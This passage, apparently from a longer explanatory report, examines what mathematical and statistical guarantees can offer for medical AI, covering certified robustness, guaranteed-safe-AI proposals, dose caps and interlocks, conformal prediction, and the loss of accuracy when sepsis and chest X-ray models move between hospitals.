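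Certification also reduces accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with at least the stated radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

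Certified accuracy on chest X-rays declines similarly as the radius grows. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combined smoothing with a network that limits how much its layers can amplify a change. Certified accuracy was 81.6% at radius zero, 61.9% at 0.5 and 38.6% at 1.0. Plain smoothing with the same amount of noise gave 77.4%, 43.5% and 15.7%.

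In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Laousy, Araujo and colleagues certified models that outline organs on chest X-rays. They scored overlap with the true outline from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For lungs, the score fell from 0.97 without a certificate to 0.90 at a radius of 0.67. For clavicles, the smallest structures they outlined, it fell from 0.93 to 0.28. This is discouraging for cancer detection, since an early tumour is usually much smaller than a clavicle.

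### A stable answer can be wrong

The main problem, which a larger radius would not solve, is defining correctness. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that this has to be done in precise mathematical terms before anyone can prove that a system is correct. "The intruder is directly ahead" is easy to define using distances and angles. But nobody has a formula that determines from the pixels of a scan whether it contains a tumour, and a hospital that had one would hardly need the model.

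Researchers usually prove that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to its input, because they can define that property mathematically. A program that answers "no tumour" for every scan passes this test with an infinite radius, since no change to the scan alters its answer, but its sensitivity is zero because it misses every tumour.

Stability can even be harmful. A faint nodule might cover 100 pixels and be 15 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. On an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, it would be just under a centimetre across. Adding it to the scan that the model cleared with a radius of 0.75 would change the scan by $\sqrt{100} \times 15/255 = 0.59$, which is inside the radius. The certificate therefore guarantees, with the same 99.9% confidence, that the model would miss the nodule.

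Certified accuracy partly addresses this by counting only correct answers. But researchers check the answers against labels on a test set, so the result is again a measurement.

Other properties are easier to define. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, along with properties covering the estimate's range and the direction in which it should move. A hospital could ask for proof that a sepsis score never falls when a patient's lactate rises and everything else stays the same. This requirement would catch some absurd behaviour, but a score could meet it and still miss half the septic patients.

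### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from the network to its effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then guarantees that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

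For an insulin pump, the world model might be a set of equations for how insulin and food affect blood glucose, and the specification might be that glucose never falls below 3.9 millimoles per litre. The verifier would have to show that the pump's software meets this specification for every patient the equations describe. If the equations leave out exercise, a patient who goes for a run may still collapse from low glucose, even though the proof is valid.

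Critics think gaps like this are too large to close. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one group of proposals would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what much of our RNA does. Even with complete equations, doctors would need accurate measurements of the patient's current state to use them.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the context of use, and that it can err on the side of caution. For the pump, the equations could assume the largest fall in glucose that a dose might plausibly cause. This is a good answer for narrow tasks, but a pump that always doses for the largest fall will give too little insulin, and high glucose is also harmful. A limit on the probability of harm would be less restrictive, but for a patient's body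 the probabilities would have to come from data, which again means counting cases.

Supporters also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as ordinary code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The result is impressive, but it relies on the exact definition of addition. Tumours have no such definition, and making proofs easier would not provide one or fill the gaps in biological knowledge.

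Tegmark argues that the most capable AI systems should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison arguably supports measured guarantees rather than mathematical proofs, because the bounds for drugs come from trials on patients. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

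### Hard limits around a model

Proof is most useful in medicine when it leaves the model alone and covers a simple mechanism around it. Suppose a model recommends doses of an opioid and a few lines of ordinary code apply a cap:

$$\text{dose given} = \min(\text{dose recommended}, \text{cap})$$

The dose given can't exceed the cap, whatever the model recommends. The one-line proof holds for a network of 300 nodes or 300 billion. It assumes that the pump delivers the dose the software sends and, if the cap depends on body weight, that a nurse has entered the weight correctly.

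Engineers still need to choose the right property to prove. If they cap each dose at 5 milligrams but let the model order one every ten minutes, the patient could receive 720 milligrams in a day. The code also needs to limit the running total.

An interlock blocks an action unless a condition holds. For example, it might stop an opioid infusion whenever the patient's measured blood oxygen falls below a set level. The logic has so few states that a verifier can check all of them, including the one in which the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger and gives no reading. The sensor's accuracy still has to be tested.

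These limits also provide some of the prior evidence that Zhao and colleagues wanted before road testing, but they still allow many errors. For example, a model could recommend half the dose a patient needs without ever reaching the cap. Diagnosis has no obvious equivalent of a maximum dose, but a hospital could allow software to move scans up a radiologist's queue but not remove them. The hospital could then prove that every scan stays in the queue until a radiologist has read it, though some patients might wait longer.

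A limit can also be a small neural network. One test in the verification competition uses a network with 128 hidden nodes that sorts medical queries into two classes. Its designers suggest that such networks could screen what reaches a larger chatbot. The designers generate many rewordings of a query, convert each into 30 numbers with a language model, and find the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, so if a patient uses a wording that nobody generated, the numbers may fall outside every box.

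## Can a model nobody can inspect be given a guaranteed error rate?

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't inspect how it works. Conformal prediction, like randomized smoothing, doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it limits how often the answers are wrong rather than how easily small changes to the input alter them. The hospital runs the model on cases whose answers it knows, then uses the results to decide how far to rely on the model's output for the next patient. The guarantee holds for any model, though it is useless if the model is bad.

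### A list of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and gives a probability to each of three diagnoses: mole, keratosis (a harmless growth) and melanoma. The hospital wants a list of diagnoses that includes the right one for at least 80% of patients, so the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.2. It proceeds as follows:

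1. Gather a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Here $n$ is 9, far fewer than a real hospital should use.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here that is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$.
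4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than that one.

If the nine scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.85, the eighth is 0.62. The list therefore includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.38. If the model rates a patient's lesion as 90% likely to be a mole, the list contains only mole. If it gives 45% for melanoma, 40% for mole and 15% for keratosis, the list contains melanoma and mole. If the probabilities are 36%, 33% and 31%, the list is empty, which counts as an error. A hospital could send patients with empty lists straight to a dermatologist.

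The guarantee comes from exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could have come in any order. Once the new patient's true diagnosis is known, that patient has a score too, which makes ten scores in total. If any order was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The list contains the right diagnosis whenever the new score ranks eighth or lower, which has a probability of 8 in 10. In general, if no scores are tied,

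$$P(\text{the list contains the right answer}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Nothing in this argument depends on how the model works. The $+1$ accounts for the new patient, and it matters when cases are few. For a 90% target with eight calibration cases, the formula asks for the ninth-lowest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the list has to include every diagnosis.

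The formula also works on real records. Zhang (2026), in *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting*, calibrated a liver-disease model on 437 people from a Chinese screening programme. With a 90% target, the lists contained the right answer for 91.3% of the test group.

### Lists that are too long to help

A poor model still meets the target because its lists are longer. If its probabilities were random noise, the lists would be random too, but long enough to contain the right answer as often as the target requires.

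*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) tests a model that uses recordings of electrical activity in the womb to produce lists of possible outcomes. Nearly 90% of the lists contained the true outcome, as intended, but 72.7% contained both possible outcomes. A list with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the errors fell among the remaining 27.3%. If exactly 90% of the lists contained the true outcome, about 37% of the model's definite answers were wrong.

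Longer lists can still help. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, found that when the model's first choice was wrong, the list still contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. For one breast-cancer patient, the list included an aggressive type that needs prompt treatment, while "indeterminate" alone would have led to more tests and a delay. But a list of every possible type would score 100%, so the figure means little unless we also know how long the lists were. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, several experts labelled each image of cervical cells. The lists reliably contained the true class, but they often added classes that the experts thought unlikely.

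### Unlucky calibration sets

The 80% in the skin example is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one and then uses it for many patients. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this makes the usual guarantee misleading in medicine, where calibration sets are often small.

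With ten cases and a 90% target, the method uses the highest of the ten scores. Coverage will be below 85% if all ten cases come from the easiest 85% of the population, which has a probability of $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$. When Kladny and colleagues tried this on images of colon tissue, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. Shortfalls this large disappeared with sets of 200 cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

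Another way to reduce the problem is full conformal prediction, which uses every labelled case for both training and calibration instead of setting some aside. However, it has to refit the model for each possible answer for each new patient. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, first discard unlikely answers and then refit only a simple final stage, which cuts the extra time to about 30 milliseconds per image. Coverage varied less than with the split version, but the method needs access to the model's internal representation of each image, which a vendor may not provide.

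### Testing every threshold

Hospital A's fictional sepsis guarantee had a confidence level of 95%, so a guarantee that holds only on average over possible calibration sets would not support it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that provides a confidence level and works for almost any measure of error. The hospital tries a range of thresholds on its calibration set and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high. It may use only the thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis.

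Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that at least 90% of the brain scans its model flags are abnormal. The error rate is then the share of flagged scans that are normal, and its limit is 10%. For each threshold, the hospital counts the flagged scans and how many of them are normal. It then uses the binomial formula from ordinary testing to calculate how often a model with an error rate of exactly 10% would make so few errors.

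| Threshold | Scans flagged | Normal scans among them | Chance of so few errors at a 10% error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 1.5% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 80 | 3 | 3.5% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 120 | 8 | 14% | Fail |

A threshold of 0.80 fails because 14% is above the hospital's 5% risk limit, even though 93% of the flagged scans were abnormal.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, the limit becomes 1.7% and only 0.95 passes. A less conservative approach is to start at the strictest threshold, work downwards and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, so the hospital can choose 0.90. The hospital must fix the order before looking at the calibration data.

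The guarantee can still fail, but only as often as the hospital has agreed to accept. In an experiment with small photographs, *Learn then Test* allowed a 10% risk of failure, and the most efficient version of the method exceeded its error limits in about 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The method assumes that calibration cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same population, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

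### Letting the model abstain

With a single threshold, the model must flag or clear every scan, so a better positive predictive value (PPV) usually means a worse negative predictive value (NPV). With two thresholds, the model can flag scans that score above the upper one, clear those that score below the lower one and abstain on the rest, which go to a radiologist without a recommendation. The hospital can then set the upper threshold for the PPV it wants and the lower one for the NPV.

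Using only the predictions above a confidence threshold can make an otherwise impossible target reachable, because the model has to be accurate only where it is confident. If its most confident answers were often wrong, no threshold would meet the target, and the hospital would learn that it can't offer the guarantee.

Abstention also suits how some clinicians want to receive results. For *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed four clinicians. One radiologist wanted a few labels such as "highly confident" or "uncertain" and advised developers, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%."

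A model can meet its target by rarely answering. If it flags 30 extremely clear scans a year and abstains on all the others, it can have an excellent positive predictive value and still be nearly worthless. A guarantee on predictive values therefore needs to come with the abstention rate and the share of sick patients the model flags.

### Triage of head scans in Boston

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues tried this approach in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (2024), using a model from Massachusetts General Hospital that reads head CT scans. Its developers had trained it to detect bleeding, but on ordinary hospital scans it also picked up tumours and other major abnormalities. The method sorted patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups, with a guaranteed positive predictive value in the first group and a guaranteed negative predictive value in the second.

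The researchers had two sets of past exams from the hospital. The larger contained 9,122 consecutive exams. A text-matching program extracted their labels from radiologists' reports, and a senior neuroradiologist checked them. The smaller contained 827 consecutive exams, which a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience carefully labelled. The researchers used 3,000 exams from the larger set to fit and calibrate the method, then tested it on the rest of that set and on the smaller set.

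They aimed for a PPV of 90% and an NPV of 95%. According to their summary, the method abstained on 14% of scans and produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single threshold with an NPV of 95%. The share of flagged scans that were normal fell from 45% to 5%. These figures imply that the number of flagged scans fell from about 520 to about 160. Roughly 130 patients with real abnormalities were therefore no longer flagged, and their scans would no longer go to the front of the radiologist's queue.

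The summary is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results. These are the figures for the same targets and the same version of the method:

| | Rest of the larger set | Smaller, carefully labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (target 90%) | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| NPV (target 95%) | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Abstention | 4.8% | 8.2% |

Neither abstention rate is 14%. The closest figure for this version with an NPV target of 95% is 13.9%, from the smaller set with a stricter PPV target. The NPV in that test was also 89.3%, below the target, so the 14% may describe a test in which the NPV half of the guarantee failed.

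That failure matters more than the discrepancy. In the smaller set, 10.7% of the scans that the model cleared were abnormal, more than twice the limit. The NPV on the larger set was also slightly below the target, but chance could explain that shortfall. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues attribute the failure to the labels. The radiologists who wrote the routine reports sometimes missed an abnormality, so the scan was labelled normal in the calibration set. When the model missed the same abnormality, the method counted its answer as correct. The specialist who labelled the smaller set was less likely to miss it.

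In effect, the method had limited how often the model disagreed with routine reports, not how often it was wrong about patients. Adding more exams with the same kind of label would not have fixed this. A hospital that wants an NPV guarantee probably has to either pay specialists to label a calibration set or follow patients long enough to find out what they had.

The study gives a good reason to calibrate thresholds instead of choosing them by hand. A rule that a neuroradiologist wrote for the same model flagged a scan if at least three of its slices had a probability of 0.9 or more, and cleared it if no more than one slice was above 0.6. On the smaller set, this rule had a PPV of 92%, an NPV of 94% and an abstention rate of 17%, but on the larger set its PPV fell to 70%. The calibrated thresholds kept PPV above 90% on both sets, although the neuroradiologist's rule had the higher NPV on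 the smaller one.

One of the study's formulas could mislead anyone who copies it. The PPV error should be the share of flagged scans that are normal:

$$P(\text{normal} \mid \text{flagged})$$

The formula printed as the study's goal is the share of normal scans that the model flags, among those it answers. That can be very different from the share of flagged scans that are normal. At fictional hospital B, the alert flagged only 10% of healthy patients, but 84% of its alerts were false. The printed formula appears to be a notation error, since the study's calculation divides by the number of flagged scans and its results are predictive values.

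### Use with live patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from stored records. Published examples of hospitals using a conformal guarantee of PPV or NPV on live patients are hard to find. The nearest is probably COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's conformal component, which recognises unfamiliar cases, such as those with missing or mistyped data, and labels them "indeterminate".

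The university has since used COMPOSER in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares outcomes there before and after its introduction. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a newer version. When COMPOSER's score is borderline, a language model looks for evidence of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung.

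This shows that a system that abstains on some patients can work in a busy department. It is weak evidence for the guarantees, because the conformal component identifies patients the model should not score but does not limit how many of the model's alerts are false.

### Ninety per cent of whom?

All the guarantees so far are marginal, meaning they hold on average over all patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example. Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method whose lists always include the right answer for group A and never include it for group B still has the promised 90% coverage.

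Patients would prefer a conditional guarantee, which holds for people like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. A marginal guarantee of 95% would allow such statements to be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else.

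No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual without further assumptions. A hospital might have thousands of calibration cases, but none with exactly the same age, blood pressure and test results as the next patient. People with that combination might react to the drug in a completely different way, and data from other people can't rule this out. A method that has to be right for every possible population must therefore give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats this as a fundamental limit and looks for weaker, achievable guarantees.

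One compromise is to protect every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, without naming the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues point out that a method can do this by being wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, the method is wrong for at most $0.5\% / 10\% = 5\%$ of that group. But this requires ranges with 99.5% coverage, which are usually much wider than ranges with 95% coverage. They proved that no method can do substantially better for all such groups at once.

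Doctors also assume that similar patients will respond similarly, and statisticians can use this kind of assumption to get close to conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. The result is only as reliable as the assumption, and it is least reliable for unusual patients, who have few similar cases to compare with.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

A hospital that names its groups in advance can get a guarantee for each one. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, using only its own cases to set its threshold. This also works for groups defined by diagnosis. If hospital A calibrates its alert only on patients who had sepsis, it can guarantee a sensitivity of 85% on average, or use Learn then Test to add a confidence level. As in ordinary testing, each group needs enough cases of its own.

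Lu and colleagues tried group calibration on 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, dividing patients by skin type on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest. With a 90% target, calibrating each group separately made coverage only slightly more even, reducing their measure of the difference between groups from 0.026 to 0.024. A similar measure of the difference in list length rose from 3.5 to 9.7. People with the lightest and darkest skin got the longest lists. The darkest type made up only about 4% of the photographs, which may explain part of this.

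Equal coverage therefore doesn't make the model equally useful. A dermatologist can do more with a list of three conditions than with a list of thirty, even if both include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. Separate calibration at least makes the model's weakness visible. Improving the model for people with dark skin would require more photographs of them.

Separate calibration also breaks down when groups overlap, since a 75-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solved this problem by replacing the single threshold with one that depends on all the groups to which a patient belongs. For each chosen group $G$, their basic method guarantees that

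$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage in } G \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1) \times \text{share of patients in } G}$$

The lower limit protects patients, and the upper limit shows how much longer than necessary the lists might become. With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage in a group with a tenth of the patients lies between 90% and 92%. With only 1,000 cases, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula doesn't rule out lists that contain every possible answer. A randomized version from Gibbs and colleagues achieves exactly 90%, but it could give two identical patients different lists, which might be hard to justify in a clinic. Their method can also protect against specified changes in the mix of patients.

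These guarantees still hold only on average over calibration sets, so Kladny and colleagues' criticism applies to them too. They also cover only the groups specified in advance.

### Bounds for generated text

A chatbot could summarise a patient's notes in an unlimited number of ways, so a list of possible answers makes little sense. Researchers can instead score each piece of text and bound the scores. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to choose prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a language model before a user's question.

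The developer writes several candidate prompts and runs each on a sample of real questions. A scoring rule gives each response a loss, usually between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). The method then calculates an upper bound on each prompt's loss and keeps the prompts whose bound is below a chosen limit. To bound the average loss, it uses Learn then Test, with prompts in place of thresholds. Zollo and colleagues describe a company that combines five instructions with five sample conversations to make 25 prompts. The company wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses will have a toxicity score below 0.05.

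The average loss is often the wrong quantity to bound, because good summaries don't make up for one that leaves out an allergy. The method can also bound the average loss among the worst 15% of responses, or the difference in loss between groups of users. These bounds need more data than a bound on the average, because they depend on the rarer bad responses. The researchers tested the method on chat, computer code and summaries of medical questions, using open models with up to 40 billion parameters. The mathematics is the same for a model of any size, but a provider that updates its model without notice would invalidate the bound.

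The guarantee applies to the score, so it is only as good as the scoring rule. One rule in the study, ROUGE, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference written by a person. If the reference reads "patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily" and the model writes "50 mg", six of the seven words match, an overlap of 86%, but a tenfold overdose of this blood thinner could kill the patient.

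Another language model can do the scoring and may catch the wrong dose, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 70% of serious errors, and the method shows that the scorer will flag a serious error in at most 2% of summaries. The true rate could then be as high as $2 / 0.7 \approx 2.9\%$. To estimate the share of errors the scorer catches, clinicians have to read a sample of summaries and find the serious errors themselves. If they find only 20, of which the scorer caught 14, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 46% to 88%. At 46%, the true rate could be as high as 4.3%.

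## Why do results from one hospital fail at another, and what survives of the guarantee?

Every statistical bound discussed so far assumes that the cases used for testing or calibration resemble later cases. A hospital that buys a model tested somewhere else usually can't rely on this assumption. Distribution shift, the difference between the old data and the new, takes several forms, which weaken different parts of a guarantee.

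### How hospitals differ

The mix of patients may differ between hospitals. In pure covariate shift, some kinds of patient are more common at one hospital, but a patient with given features is equally likely to have the disease at either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a sepsis alert at three Boston-area hospitals. The alert caught 35% of septic patients under 34, 59% of those aged 34 to 69, 67% of those over 69, and 62% overall. Just over half of the septic patients were in the oldest group. If another hospital's septic patients were split evenly among the three age groups, the same alert would catch about 54% of them, even if it worked just as well at any given age.

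The disease may be more common at one hospital than at another, even if sick patients look the same at both (label shift). In the fictional example, the disease was rarer at hospital B than at hospital A, which is why the same alert had a much lower positive predictive value (PPV) at B.

The relation between the signs and the disease may also change (concept shift), so that the same record calls for a different answer. This can happen because people define the disease differently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared its scores with three established definitions. Sepsis was present in 5,832 visits under the definition that researchers mostly use, and in 2,366 under the one behind American hospital quality reports. The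 patients and scores were the same each time, but the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.89 for the first definition, 0.94 for the second and 0.85 for the third, which public health agencies use. A vendor who guarantees to catch 85% of sepsis cases therefore has to specify which definition of sepsis it means.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, between December 2018 and October 2019 according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).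 Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of the septic patients and often gave false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor also contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics has often already thought of infection. The model that associated oral vancomycin with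 *C. difficile* had the same fault. Tuttle and colleagues also found that the Epic model's published AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 at different hospitals. A hospital could not have predicted from Epic's own figure where in that range its result would fall.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong and colleagues tested the revised version on 227,091 visits at four hospital systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

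| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The revised model did better than the original at all four sites, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the threshold did not transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

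Correcting for disease frequency alone would not have helped much either. If MetroHealth had calculated PPV from Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and its own, lower sepsis rate, it would have expected about 6% of its alerts to be correct. The real figure was 20%, because specificity had changed too. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, where patients are often sicker and more complicated. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral centres, which have many such patients.

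The 60% figure also excludes patients who became septic in the first hour of care without a blood count, because the model is unreliable that early without one. At Michigan these were 30% of all septic patients. If the model helps none of them, it caught about 42% of Michigan's cases in time, not 60%. The true accuracy may be lower still, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals switched models, which is somewhat reassuring.

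A model's measured performance can depend as much on how analysts score its predictions as on which hospital they test it in. Tuttle and colleagues tested the revised model without local tuning. When they judged each hospital stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%. When they judged the same patients' predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. A buyer who compares a vendor's per-stay figure with a local hourly figure will see a large drop even without distribution shift.

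### Reading the scanner instead of the lung

The Epic studies show that performance varies, but they can't fully explain why. An experiment with chest X-rays came closer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each on patients it had not seen. The AUCs were:

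| Trained on | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. They seemed to do just as well in Indiana, but only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, so a substantial drop could have gone unnoticed.

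In a test not shown in the table, Zech and colleagues ran the third network on NIH and Mount Sinai patients mixed together. Its AUC was 0.931, far higher than at either hospital alone, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test.

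A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Most parts of an image were enough to identify its hospital even without the token.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. To check whether the networks were using this one, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain enough that their confidence intervals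 overlap, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be chance. A developer who saw only the mixed test would have chosen the network that scored lower in Indiana.

Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their images every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could again use the scanner to help predict it. The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only after going through the images by hand.

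Shortcuts probably explain only part of the weaker results between hospitals. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used. Some of the networks' apparent errors at a new hospital may therefore have come from differences in labelling.

### Subgroups that an average conceals

A model can rely on a shortcut that works at every hospital but fails for the patients who most need help. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, report that one model's AUC was more than 15% lower for patients without a drain than for patients with one. An alert would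 be useful for the patients without a drain because they have not been treated.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon use the term "hidden stratification" for clinically important subgroups within a single label. They imagine a cancer detector with a sensitivity of 95%, equal to that of doctors, and an aggressive type of cancer that makes up 5% of cases. The detector could miss every aggressive cancer and still have a sensitivity of 95%. Doctors with the same average would probably make different mistakes, because they are trained to watch for the dangerous type. According to Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, models tend to do badly on subgroups that are rare, poorly labelled or easy to confuse with something else.

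In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues looked for such gaps in four chest X-ray models, using 410 images from a community health system in Ontario. Average sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points below the figures the developers had reported. For critical findings, such as air around the heart, it was 43.4 points below. That estimate comes from only 40 images and has a confidence interval of 27 to 60 points, but even a 27-point shortfall would matter to a hospital that wanted to use the models for triage.

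A guarantee can also fail at a new hospital because of a hidden subgroup on which the model performs worse. If untreated collapsed lungs are a tenth of cases at the hospital that tested the model and half of cases at the one that bought it, sensitivity will fall, and the buyer will have no obvious way of seeing why.

### Equal on the test, unequal in use

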